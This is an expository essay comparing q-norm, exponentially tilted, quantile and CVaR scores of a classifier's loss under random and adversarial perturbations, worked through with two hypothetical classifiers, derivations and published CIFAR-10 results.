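# Scoring classifiers by q-norms, quantiles and CVaR of the perturbation loss

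## The loss around one input and the choice of perturbations

A classifier assigns one of a fixed list of labels to an input, such as "cat" or "truck" to a photograph. Its robustness is how well its labels stay correct when the input changes slightly, whether from sensor noise, a small tilt of the camera or a deliberate attack. Its loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. For a long time, researchers scored robustness either by averaging the loss over random changes or by looking for the single change that made the loss largest. In 2021 Rice, Bair and colleagues argued in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that people probably want something between the two, and proposed the q-norm score, an average that gives extra weight to large losses. Other scores between the two are the quantile, which ignores the small share of changes that do the most damage, and conditional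 value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the loss over only that share.

All of these scores summarize how the loss varies around an input. Two scores can therefore disagree because their formulas differ, or because they were computed with different perturbations or with different probabilities for the same perturbations.

### The loss as a random quantity

A neural network that sorts images into ten classes produces ten numbers, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines it equivalently as the cross-entropy between the network's output and a distribution with all its probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5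 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, with no upper limit. The cruder zero-one loss is 0 if the network predicts the correct label and 1 if it doesn't. A cross-entropy below 0.69 guarantees a zero-one loss of 0, because the correct label then has more than half the probability. Above 0.69, the prediction may be right or wrong, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

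The classifier is h, the input is x, its correct label is y, and the loss is ℓ. A perturbation is a vector δ that turns the input into x + δ, and the perturbation set Δ contains every allowed δ. For images, Δ is usually a box, in which each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so the box has 3,072 dimensions. A typical ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

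A perturbation distribution adds something that the set lacks, namely how often each perturbation occurs. Hold the classifier, the input and the label fixed and draw δ from this distribution. The loss ℓ(h(x + δ), y) then becomes a random quantity, the perturbation loss, here written L. Three summaries of it matter from the start:

- The mean, E[L], is the average loss over random perturbations.
- The maximum is the largest value of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ. (Strictly it is a supremum, the least upper bound.) The distribution plays no part in it.
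- The essential supremum is the smallest number t for which the probability of L > t is zero.

The essential supremum never exceeds the maximum, so *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a weaker adversary. The two differ when the highest losses occur only on a set of perturbations with probability zero. For example, if a classifier errs at exactly one point of the box, the maximum of its zero-one loss is 1, but the essential supremum under uniform noise is 0 because a random draw has zero probability of hitting that point. The two are equal when the loss is continuous and the distribution covers the whole box, because a loss that exceeds t at one point also exceeds t throughout a small region around it, and that region has positive probability. This is why Rice and colleagues state their result about the worst-case end of the q-norm for smooth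 losses and exclude the zero-one loss.

For the zero-one loss, the gap matters less when choosing a classifier than when scoring one. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) proves that ignoring sets of perturbations with probability zero does not change the lowest achievable adversarial risk, though it may change the risk of a particular classifier. The proof assumes that the classifier can be any measurable division of the input space and that the distribution of perturbations covers the whole neighborhood, as uniform noise on a ball does.

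Three training methods and one attack recur in this field. Standard training adjusts the network to lower its average loss on unperturbed training inputs. Noise augmentation, which Robey and colleagues trace back to 1992, trains on randomly perturbed copies of the inputs to lower the mean perturbation loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that searches for a damaging perturbation by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss, returning to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the perturbation set. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that an attack such as PGD finds. PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum loss over the perturbation set. The "adversarial loss" in most experiments is such a lower bound.

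Two invented classifiers show how much the mean and the maximum of the perturbation loss can differ. Suppose their losses at some input are as follows.

| Classifier | Perturbation loss (probability) | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (0.989), 2 (0.01), 8 (0.001) | 0.127 | 8 |
| B | 0.4 (0.99), 1 (0.01) | 0.406 | 1 |

Classifier A puts about 90% probability on the correct label for nearly all perturbations, but only 0.03% for one in a thousand. Classifier B usually puts 67% on the correct label and never less than 37%. A has about a third of B's mean loss but eight times its maximum loss. A's rare large losses add only 0.008 to its mean, so they are hard to notice from the mean alone.

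### Uniform noise, Gaussian noise and transformations

The probabilities in that table depend on the choice of perturbation distribution. The simplest choice is uniform noise on a box, which changes each coordinate independently by an amount between −ε and ε, with every value equally likely. Rounding produces similar noise. When software stores an image with fewer brightness levels, the error in each pixel is roughly uniform over an interval as wide as the gap between adjacent levels.

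Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Because the noise is unbounded, the worst case is meaningless. Rice and colleagues point out that the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the input, and far enough away the image may no longer show the same thing. A score that weights perturbations by their probability is still meaningful, because the remote ones hardly count. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) note in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that in many dimensions Gaussian noise is close to uniform on the surface of a sphere of radius σ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, the radius is 5.5 and the length of a random draw varies around it by only about 0.07, so almost no draw lands near zero, even though the density is highest there.

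Besides pixel noise, Rice and colleagues test random horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, scaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and crops of up to four pixels. Each of these transformations has a handful of parameters instead of 3,072, so a few thousand random draws can cover the range fairly densely and will often come close to the worst case. Language models have no obvious equivalent of the box of pixel perturbations. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, vary the layout of a prompt or insert typos, markup and invisible characters, with 200 random variants for each example. Their generator of variants therefore determines the perturbation distribution.

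### Random noise against the worst case

For a linear function, we can calculate exactly how much milder random noise is than an attack. Let f(x) be the sum of the 3,072 coordinates of x, and let each coordinate change by at most ε.

An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the same direction changes the output by 3,072ε. Under uniform noise, the coordinates move independently and their changes mostly cancel. A uniform draw between −ε and ε has standard deviation ε/√3, and summing d independent draws multiplies the standard deviation by √d. The output therefore has a standard deviation of ε × √(3,072/3) = 32ε. The worst-case change is 3,072/32 = 96 times this standard deviation, and in general the factor is √(3d).

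With ε = 8/255, the random change has a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, while the attacker can change the output by 96. About 95% of random draws move the output by less than about 2% of the attacker's change. The chance that a draw achieves even half the attacker's change is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities. No feasible number of random trials would find the worst case, even for a function this simple.

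Equal weights are the extreme case. For a general weight vector w, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the smallest box that contains any misclassified point with the box in which uniform noise causes a fixed small share of errors. The second box is wider by a factor of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio equals √d for equal weights and 1 when only one coordinate has a nonzero weight, because no noise in other coordinates can then cancel its effect. Weights in a random direction give about 0.8√d, so the factor of 96 above would drop to about 77. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already established a √d law for linear classifiers under uniform random noise.

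Neural networks are not linear, but the law carries over if the boundary between two classes is roughly flat near the input. Franceschi and colleagues tested this on VGG-19, an image network, with 200 photographs. They searched for the noise level at which 1.5% of random perturbations changed the label, and their formula predicted it closely for every noise shape they tried. They also reduced the number of brightness levels in 8,000 photographs. Most could go down to about 3 bits per color value, with visible damage, and keep their label. (The worst-case distances in these tests came from an attack algorithm, so they are estimates too.)

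Han and colleagues use the central limit theorem to show that a weighted sum of many independent noise terms is close to Gaussian under mild conditions, whatever the distribution of the single terms. Uniform and Gaussian noise of equal standard deviation should therefore give nearly the same result for a roughly linear classifier. Dependence between coordinates, however, can change the result greatly. Suppose that all 3,072 coordinates shift by the same random amount between −ε and ε, as when a whole picture gets brighter or darker. Each coordinate has the same distribution as before, and the box is the same, but the standard deviation of the output rises from 32ε to 1,774ε. The worst case is then only 1.7 times the standard deviation.

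The second refinement concerns the average output, which symmetric noise leaves unchanged when the function is linear. Zhou and colleagues found that for many internal features of language models, the average over perturbed prompts differs from the value for the clean prompt. Random perturbations can thus push a nonlinear model in a consistent direction, which a calculation of spread alone would miss.

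### Searching for a damaging distribution

Most work on random perturbations takes the distribution as given. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), for instance, includes it in the definition as a local input distribution, which earlier papers call the "input model". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that assessors rarely know which distribution a system will meet, and that the uniform and Gaussian choices in the literature were only illustrations. They propose searching for a damaging distribution instead.

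Non-parametric probabilistic robustness is based on the probability that a classifier labels x + δ correctly when δ is drawn from a distribution ω, which is one minus the failure probability. The robustness at x is the lowest value of this probability over an admissible set of distributions ω, all confined to the box. A classifier's overall robustness is the average over inputs. The q-norm instead keeps the distribution fixed and changes how the losses are averaged.

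The new measure is at most the result for any single admissible distribution, such as uniform noise, and at least the share of inputs that withstand every perturbation in the box. If the admissible set includes distributions with all their probability on one point, the search can place that point on an adversarial example, and the measure reduces to the worst case. The measure therefore depends on which distributions are admissible, and the definition does not specify this.

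In practice Wang and colleagues restrict the search to Gaussian mixtures, which are distributions built from 3, 7 or 12 bell-shaped clusters. A small auxiliary network reads features of the image, the label or both, and outputs the weights, centers and covariances of the clusters. They draw a perturbation in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarge it to image size by smooth interpolation and squeeze it into the box. Gradient descent then adjusts the auxiliary network to shrink the margin between the correct label's score and the highest score of any wrong label, while the classifier stays fixed. Finally, they draw fresh perturbations for test images and count how often the predicted label stays correct, using only images that the classifier gets right without perturbation.

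For ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, the learned distribution left 76.29% of labels correct. Uniform noise left 97.21%, Gaussian noise 95.28% and Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, 95.13%. A three-step PGD attack left 3.10%, and AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, left none. The three standard noises are within about two points of each other, roughly as the central-limit argument suggests, while the learned distribution is about 20 points lower. Its perturbations can have a nonzero center and vary smoothly across neighboring pixels. Independent noise lacks both features, and they probably explain most of the drop. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, the learned distribution left between 52% and 87% of labels correct, compared with 83% to 97% for uniform noise. The difference is smaller in smaller boxes. At 4/255, ResNet18 kept 96.77%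 of labels correct under the learned distribution and 99.71% under uniform noise.

Apart from sampling error, these percentages are upper bounds on the quantity in the definition. A search over mixtures covers only part of the admissible set, and Wang and colleagues prove that this restriction can only make the estimate too optimistic. The size of the error is hard to judge because the result depends heavily on the design of the search. For the same ResNet18 and the same box, their variants range from 85.36% down to 36.92%. The lowest figure came from a search directly in pixel space, which they left out of the main experiments because it took a lot of computation and was unstable. Some searches also clearly fell short. In theory, a distribution that may depend on the image should do at least as much damage as one that may not, but with seven clusters the image-dependent search left 84.17%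 correct and the independent one 73.25%. These numbers do not fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Under uniform noise, ResNet18 comes first of four networks on CIFAR-10. Under the learned distributions it comes third, more than ten points behind the deeper ResNet50. But each network supplied the image features for the search against itself, and ResNet50's features produce a weak search against any target, leaving accuracy at about 86% for all four networks. When ResNet18's features are used for both targets, ResNet50's lead over ResNet18 shrinks to about four points. ResNet50 stays first whichever network supplies the features, so the change of leader looks real, though the ten-point gap seems exaggerated.

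Comparing the defenses requires counting the images that a classifier gets wrong from the start, which the percentages above leave out. Adversarial training raises their number. ResNet18's accuracy on clean images was 87.72% after standard training and 72.42% after adversarial training. Multiplying the percentages above by these accuracies gives the share of all test images that are classified correctly, averaged over perturbations. Under uniform noise this share is 85% for standard training and 72% for adversarial training, but under the learned distributions it is 67% and 69%. The two-point lead of adversarial training is small given how much the searches vary, but a stronger search is unlikely to reverse it. The standard network classifies 32% of all images correctly under the pixel-space search, whereas the adversarially trained one classifies 37% correctly even under AutoAttack.

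## Scoring with the q-norm

To compute the q-norm score for one input, Rice and colleagues raise the perturbation loss L to a power q of at least 1, take the mean over the perturbation distribution, and then take the q-th root:

S(q) = (E[L^q])^(1/q)

At q = 1, the q-norm is the mean loss over random perturbations. No value of q gives the loss on the clean input. At q = 2, a loss of 8 counts 6,400 times as much as a loss of 0.1 in the expectation, compared with 80 times at q = 1. Taking the q-th root returns the result to the scale of the loss, so a classifier with a loss of 0.3 at every perturbation scores 0.3 at every q. The loss must be nonnegative, as cross-entropy is. The zero-one loss equals its own q-th power, so its score is the probability of misclassification raised to the power 1/q.

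The q here is unrelated to the p of an "ℓp-ball", as Rice and colleagues stress in a footnote. An ℓp-ball is a perturbation set containing every δ whose length is at most ε, where the length is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p over the coordinates. It is a box when p = ∞ and an ordinary round ball when p = 2. So p limits which perturbations are allowed, while q determines how to average the loss over them. Any q can be used with any perturbation set, including rotations and crops. The length of a vector falls as p rises, because it sums over coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 7 at p = 1, 5 at p = 2 and 4 at p = ∞. The score instead rises with q, because it averages over perturbations.

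The table applies the score to two hypothetical classifiers, A and B. A's loss is usually 0.1, but it is 2 with probability 0.01 and 8 with probability 0.001. B's loss is usually 0.4, but it is 1 with probability 0.01.

| q | Score of A | Score of B | Share of A's E[L^q] from the loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.406 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.410 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.419 | 86% |
| 10 | 4.01 | 0.63 | over 99.9% |
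| 100 | 7.47 | 0.955 | over 99.9% |

A scores lower than B at q = 2, ties with it at about q = 2.18, and scores higher at q = 3.

A and B change places only once, by a generalization of Descartes' rule of signs. In increasing order, the five loss values are 0.1, 0.4, 1, 2 and 8. With a plus for each of A's values and a minus for each of B's, the signs are + − − + +. They change twice, so E[L^q] can be the same for both classifiers at no more than two real values of q. These are q = 0, where both expectations equal 1, and q = 2.18. Real classifiers have far more loss values, and a pair whose losses alternate more often can change places several times.

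### Why the score rises, and where it ends

For any powers 0 < q < r, the function u^(r/q) is convex for u ≥ 0, so Jensen's inequality applied to L^q gives (E[L^q])^(r/q) ≤ E[L^r]. Taking the r-th root of both sides gives S(q) ≤ S(r). The two scores are equal only if the loss is the same at almost every perturbation. *Lp Spaces* (2024), a set of course notes, derives a more general version from Hölder's inequality, with an extra factor that depends on the total mass of the measure. For a probability distribution, the total mass is 1 and the factor disappears.

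The upper limit is the essential supremum, which I'll write as S(∞) and assume to be finite for now.

The loss exceeds S(∞) with probability zero, so S(q) is at most S(∞) for every q. For any t below S(∞), the perturbations with loss at least t have positive probability m. They contribute at least t^q × m to the expectation, so S(q) ≥ t × m^(1/q). As q grows, m^(1/q) tends to 1 and this lower bound tends to t. Since t can be arbitrarily close to S(∞), S(q) tends to S(∞). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same lower bound.

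If the loss has no finite essential supremum, the worst case is infinite and the score grows without limit as q increases, as the worked solutions in *Terence Tao's "An Epsilon of Room" Chapter 3 Exercises* show. This can happen under Gaussian noise. For example, if the loss is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, the score is 0.80 at q = 1, 1.98 at q = 10, 6.1 at q = 100 and 19.2 at q = 1,000.

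### Choosing q

The lower bound in the proof also helps with the choice of q. If a loss of M or more has probability p, then

S(q) ≥ M × p^(1/q)

so rarer failures need a larger q. The factor p^(1/q) equals one half when q = log₂(1/p). A failure with a probability of one in a thousand therefore lifts the score to at least half of M at q = 10, and one in a million does so at q = 20. (A's loss of 8 gives it a score of 4.01 at q = 10, almost exactly half.) Getting to 90% of M takes a q of about 66 for the one-in-a-thousand failure.

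Rice and colleagues evaluate networks at q = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. By the same formula, q = 100 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ and q = 1,000 to about 10⁻³⁰¹. Drawing random noise will never produce such rare events in practice, so calling the higher settings "intermediate" greatly understates how close they are to testing against an attacker. These settings also make the score hard to compute for a real network.

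A rare failure starts to outweigh the ordinary losses at a much smaller q. If the usual loss is c, a failure with probability p and loss M contributes more to E[L^q] than the ordinary perturbations once p × M^q exceeds roughly c^q, or equivalently once q exceeds log(1/p)/log(M/c). For A, whose rare loss of 8 is 80 times its usual loss, this happens at q = 1.6. B's rare loss is ten times as common as A's but only 2.5 times B's usual loss, and it outweighs the ordinary losses at q = 5. Even a failure with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would do so at about q = 16 if its loss were 80 times the usual one. A fairly small q is therefore enough for someone who just wants rare failures to affect the ranking.

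### A loss whose logarithm is linear

A and B have only a few loss values. In a real network the loss varies gradually, and ever larger losses are ever rarer. A simple model of this has an exact solution. Let the logarithm of the loss be linear in the perturbation, with the same weight w > 0 on each of d coordinates:

log L = a + w(δ₁ + … + δ_d)

The δᵢ are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The clean loss is e^a, and an attacker who sets every δᵢ to ε raises the logarithm of the loss by dεw.

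L^q is e^(qa) times a product of d factors e^(qwδᵢ). Because the coordinates are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means. Integrating e^(qwδ) over the interval and dividing by 2ε gives sinh(x)/x for each factor, where x = qεw and sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. So S(q) = e^a × (sinh(x)/x)^(d/q), and the log of the score lies (d/q) × log(sinh(x)/x) above the log of the clean loss. Dividing by the attacker's dεw leaves the fraction of the worst-case rise that the score reaches:

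log(sinh(x)/x) / x

The next table uses 3,072 coordinates, a clean loss of 0.0005 and a worst-case rise of 10 in the log of the loss, so the attacker multiplies the loss by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With these values, x = q/307.2.

| q | Fraction of the worst-case rise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 87% | 3.1 |
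| ∞ | 100% | 11 |

Even at q = 100, the score is less than twice the clean loss. For small x, the fraction is about x/6, so it is proportional to q and inversely proportional to the number of coordinates. The score gets halfway to the worst case at about q = 1,300 but reaches 99% only at about q = 220,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the perturbation distribution. If a whole picture gets brighter or darker, all coordinates shift together, so there is effectively one coordinate and x = 10q. The mean then reaches 70% of the worst-case rise, compared with 0.05% under independent noise. With five independent coordinates, roughly the number of parameters in the flips, rotations, scalings and crops that Rice and colleagues test, the score reaches half of the worst-case rise at about q = 2. A value of q that suits pixel noise therefore gives practically the worst-case loss for such transformations.

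With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct label's score minus the other label's. While the classifier is confidently right, the loss is close to e^(−m), so if the margin is linear in the perturbation, the logarithm of the loss is too, as the model assumes. Once the classifier is confidently wrong, the loss grows only in proportion to −m. In the example, the margin would fall from 7.6 to −2.4, and the worst-case loss would be about 2.5 instead of 11. The model therefore exaggerates the bottom rows of the table, but the rows up to q = 100 would barely change.

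### Does q have a meaning?

Robey and colleagues set three requirements for a compromise between the average and the worst case: it should cover the range between them, have an interpretable parameter that controls it, and be feasible to train with. They accept that the q-norm covers the range, but object that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes q hard to choose or interpret. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. In their own experiments, Robey and colleagues chose q for the competing q-norm method by cross-validation from 10, 100 and 1,000.

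Their objection is about training, but it applies to scoring as well. The log-linear example supports it, since the q-norm with the same q can be close to the mean under one kind of noise and close to the maximum under another.

One possible reply comes from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches a level v with probability at most its mean divided by v. Taking L^q as the quantity and u^q as the level gives

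P(L ≥ u) ≤ (S(q)/u)^q

A score thus bounds the probability that the loss reaches any threshold u. If S(100) is half of u, for instance, that probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

To show how useful this is, the table gives the bound for classifier A's largest loss and for 0.69, the cross-entropy below which a prediction must be correct.

| q | Bound on P(L ≥ 8) | Bound on P(L ≥ 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
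| 1 | 0.016 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | above 1 |
| True value | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The bound is nearly exact for the largest loss from q = 3 onward, but it is poor at every q for the threshold that matters for misclassification. The best choice there, about q = 1.4, gives a bound of 14%, roughly 13 times the true value. From q = 3 onward, the score is larger than the threshold, so the bound is useless. For B, the best bound is 12%, against a true value of 1%.

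Markov's inequality does much better in the log-linear example. Hoeffding's inequality put the chance that uniform noise achieves half the attacker's change below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, while Markov's with q of about 550 puts it below 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. But finding that q required choosing the threshold first, then searching for the power with the smallest bound. The reply therefore explains what a score means together with a threshold, but not what q = 550 means by itself.

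Classifiers with the same high score can also fail at very different rates. A classifier with a constant loss of 0.84 has the same score as A at q = 3, but its loss is above 0.69 at every perturbation, while A's is above 0.69 at only 1.1% of them. A lower bound on the failure rate requires an upper bound M on the loss. If L never exceeds M, then E[L^q] ≤ u^q + M^q × P(L > u), so P(L > u) ≥ (S(q)^q − u^q)/M^q. For A, with q = 10, u = 1 and M = 8, this lower bound is 0.001, and the true value is 0.011. An attack such as PGD cannot supply M, because it finds only a lower bound on the maximum loss. The upper bound from Markov's inequality can also be wrong in practice, because it holds for the true score and an estimate of the score may be too low.

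I think the objection mostly stands, then, for anyone who wants to read a failure rate off the score.

 The score is more useful for certifying that severe losses are extremely rare.

### The exponentially tilted mean

The exponentially tilted mean also runs from the average to the worst case, but it uses an exponential where the q-norm uses a power:

T(t) = (1/t) × log E[e^(tL)]

In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), Li, Beirami and colleagues take the average over training examples. A positive t emphasizes the examples with the largest losses, and a negative t reduces the influence of outliers such as mislabeled examples. They tested random outliers and left adversarial robustness to future work. Robey and colleagues write the formula with an average over perturbations, and object to t for the same reasons they object to q. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical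 Risk* (2024) equates the formula's version for a whole distribution with the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972.

The tilted mean T(t) tends to the ordinary mean as t tends to 0, to the essential supremum as t tends to infinity, and to the essential infimum as t tends to minus infinity. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves that the tilted mean never falls as t rises, assuming a generalized linear model. For positive t the result holds for any loss, because T(t) is the logarithm of the q-norm of e^L with q = t, and the proof by Jensen's inequality carries over. Conversely, log S(q), the logarithm of the q-norm of L, is the tilted mean of log L with t = q.

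The two scores behave alike for A and B. A has the lower tilted mean up to about t = 0.67, and B has the lower one after that. At t = 1, the tilted mean is 1.42 for A and 0.41 for B.

Li and colleagues also give a formula that helps to interpret t. An adversary may replace the perturbation distribution P with any other distribution Q, but pays for the change:

T(t) = maximum over Q of { mean loss under Q − KL(Q‖P)/t }

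The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. The penalty per unit of divergence is 1/t, so a larger t penalizes the adversary less for concentrating on damaging perturbations. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) plots the adversary's chosen distribution over perturbations between −5 and 5, with the worst case near 5. The distribution is nearly uniform when the penalty is high and concentrates near 5 when the penalty is low, though even then every perturbation has some probability.

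The same formula applied to log L gives q a similar meaning, with 1/q as the penalty per unit of divergence, measured in log loss. In the log-linear example at q = 1,000, the adversary's distribution reaches 69.6% of the worst-case rise on average. The penalty subtracts 27.2 percentage points, leaving the 42.4% that the score reaches. The formula also explains the rule for rare failures, because restricting P to an event of probability p gives a divergence of log(1/p), which implies S(q) ≥ M × p^(1/q). For the tilted mean the bound is T(t) ≥ M − log(1/p)/t, so rarity subtracts a fixed amount from the loss instead of a percentage. This partly answers the objection, since q and t have a definite meaning, but few people have a view on the right penalty for a unit of divergence.

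The practical difference between the two scores lies in how they respond to a change in the loss itself.

| Change to the loss | q-norm score | Tilted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by k > 0 | k × S(q) | k × T(kt) |
| Add c > 0 | at most S(q) + c | T(t) + c |

Multiplying every loss by the same number never changes a ranking by the q-norm. It can change a ranking by the tilted mean, because it acts like a change of t, so a value of t means little without the unit of the loss. For example, computing the cross-entropy with base-2 instead of natural logarithms multiplies it by 1.44. At t = 0.5, A has the lower tilted mean with natural logarithms (0.23, against 0.41 for B), but B has the lower one with base-2 logarithms (0.59, against 0.71 for A).

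Adding a constant to every loss causes the opposite problem. Label smoothing, for example, trains a classifier on targets that might put 91% of the probability on the correct one of ten labels and 1% on each of the others. The cross-entropy is then always 0.50 higher than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the prediction, so the two losses have the same gradients and training is the same with either. Suppose that A's and B's losses are such divergences. At q = 2.5, B has the lower q-norm score, 0.41 against 0.57. Switching to cross-entropy adds 0.50 to every loss, and A then has the lower score, 0.81 against 0.91. Both tilted means would rise by exactly 0.50 and keep their order.

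## Scoring with quantiles and CVaR

The quantile and CVaR scores use the tail mass ρ, which is easier to interpret than q or t. It is a fraction of the perturbations, counted from the most damaging down. The quantile score V(ρ) is the loss at the cutoff for this fraction, formally the smallest u for which P(L > u) ≤ ρ. The CVaR score C(ρ) is the mean loss over the fraction. Both scores come from finance, where the quantile of a portfolio's loss is called value-at-risk.

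| ρ | Quantile of A | Quantile of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.05, A's worst perturbations consist of 0.1% with a loss of 8, 1% with a loss of 2 and 3.9% with a loss of 0.1. The quantile is the smallest of these losses, 0.1, and the CVaR is their weighted mean, 0.0319/0.05 = 0.64. So A is better by the quantile and B is better by CVaR. A has the lower quantile whenever ρ is at least 0.011 but the lower CVaR only when ρ is above about 0.07, so the scores disagree between those two values.

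### Pitfalls in the definitions

A's ordinary loss of 0.1 occurs at 98.9% of perturbations, and only a small part of these belongs to the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, split the probability at the quantile in this way. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of the losses at or above the quantile. This is correct for continuous losses, and Robey and colleagues state it for that case. But at ρ = 0.05 A's quantile is 0.1 and its loss is never lower, so the shortcut gives A's plain mean, 0.127. A second shortcut, which counts only losses strictly above the quantile, gives 2.55. For B the two shortcuts give 0.41 and 1, so A has the lower score with the first and B with the second. Any finite set of random draws is also discrete, so a program that estimates CVaR from draws has to split the probability at the quantile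 too.

Ties at the quantile need similar care. Robey and colleagues' formal definition allows the loss to exceed u with probability at most ρ, while an earlier formula in the same paper requires that probability to be below ρ. B has a loss of 1 at exactly 1% of perturbations, so its quantile at ρ = 0.01 is 0.4 by the definition and 1 by the formula.

The most common mistake is misreading the index. *It begins with a boundary* indexes both scores by the tail mass ρ, but finance papers usually index them by 1 − ρ, typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Robey and colleagues index their quantile by the tail mass but their CVaR by 1 − ρ, so their "CVaR at 0.95" averages the worst 5%. They also equate the quantile at ρ with the inverse of the cumulative distribution function at ρ, although their own definition requires 1 − ρ. A reader who mistook 0.95 for the tail mass would compute 0.13 for A and 0.41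 for B, and would prefer the wrong classifier.

### The minimization formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula for CVaR that does not require the quantile in advance:

C(ρ) = minimum over a of { a + E[(L − a)₊]/ρ }

Here a is a threshold, and (L − a)₊ is the excess of the loss over a, or zero if the loss is below a.

To see why it works, raise a by a tiny amount. The first term rises by that amount, and the mean excess falls by P(L > a) times that amount. The sum therefore falls while P(L > a) is greater than ρ and rises once it is smaller, so the sum is lowest at the quantile. There it equals the mean over the worst share ρ, because every perturbation in that share has a loss equal to the quantile plus its own excess. For A at ρ = 0.05 the formula gives

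0.1 + (0.01 × 1.9 + 0.001 × 7.9)/0.05 = 0.1 + 0.538 = 0.638

Any other threshold gives too high a value. With a = 0 the sum is 2.54 and with a = 1 it is 1.34, so a poor guess at the threshold can only make a classifier look worse. If P(L > a) equals ρ over a range of thresholds, they all give the minimum. At ρ = 0.011, every a from 0.1 to 2 gives A's CVaR of 2.55, and the quantile is the smallest of these thresholds, 0.1.

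CVaR is never below the quantile, because the excess in the formula is never negative. The two are equal only when the loss has zero probability of exceeding the quantile, as for B at ρ = 0.001. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the formula for continuous losses, then extended it to discrete ones in 2002. The sum is convex in the threshold a, so a search for the best threshold cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Robey and colleagues rely on this property to train networks with CVaR.

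### The tightest convex upper bound

Robey and colleagues, citing Nemirovski and Shapiro, call CVaR the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. The claim is that CVaR is the tightest within a family of bounds that generalize Markov's inequality. It can still be far above the quantile, and for A at ρ = 0.05 it is more than six times as large.

Take a function φ that is nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex, with φ(0) = 1. It is at least 1 whenever its argument is positive, so for any level u and any scale s > 0,

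P(L > u) ≤ E[φ((L − u)/s)]

If the right-hand side is at most ρ for some s, then the quantile is at most u. The smallest u that passes this test is an upper bound on the quantile, and a lower φ gives a lower bound. But a convex φ can't go below its tangent at zero, which a suitable choice of s turns into the line 1 + z. (A flat tangent would make the test impossible to pass.) The lowest candidate is therefore φ(z) = (1 + z)₊. Substituting it and writing a for u − s turns the test into

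u ≥ a + E[(L − a)₊]/ρ

The smallest such u is CVaR, by the minimization formula.

Let p be an input's failure probability. The quantile of the zero-one loss is 0 if p ≤ ρ and 1 if p > ρ, and Robey and colleagues' quantile accuracy counts the inputs for which it is 0. *It begins with a boundary* proves that the CVaR of the zero-one loss is the smaller of p/ρ and 1. As p grows, the CVaR rises linearly until it reaches 1 at p = ρ, whereas the quantile stays at 0 up to that point and then jumps to 1. The CVaR is the smallest concave function of p that is never below the quantile. At ρ = 0.05, an input with a failure probability of 1% has a quantile of 0 and a CVaR of 0.2, and one with 4.9% has a quantile of 0 and a CVaR of 0.98.

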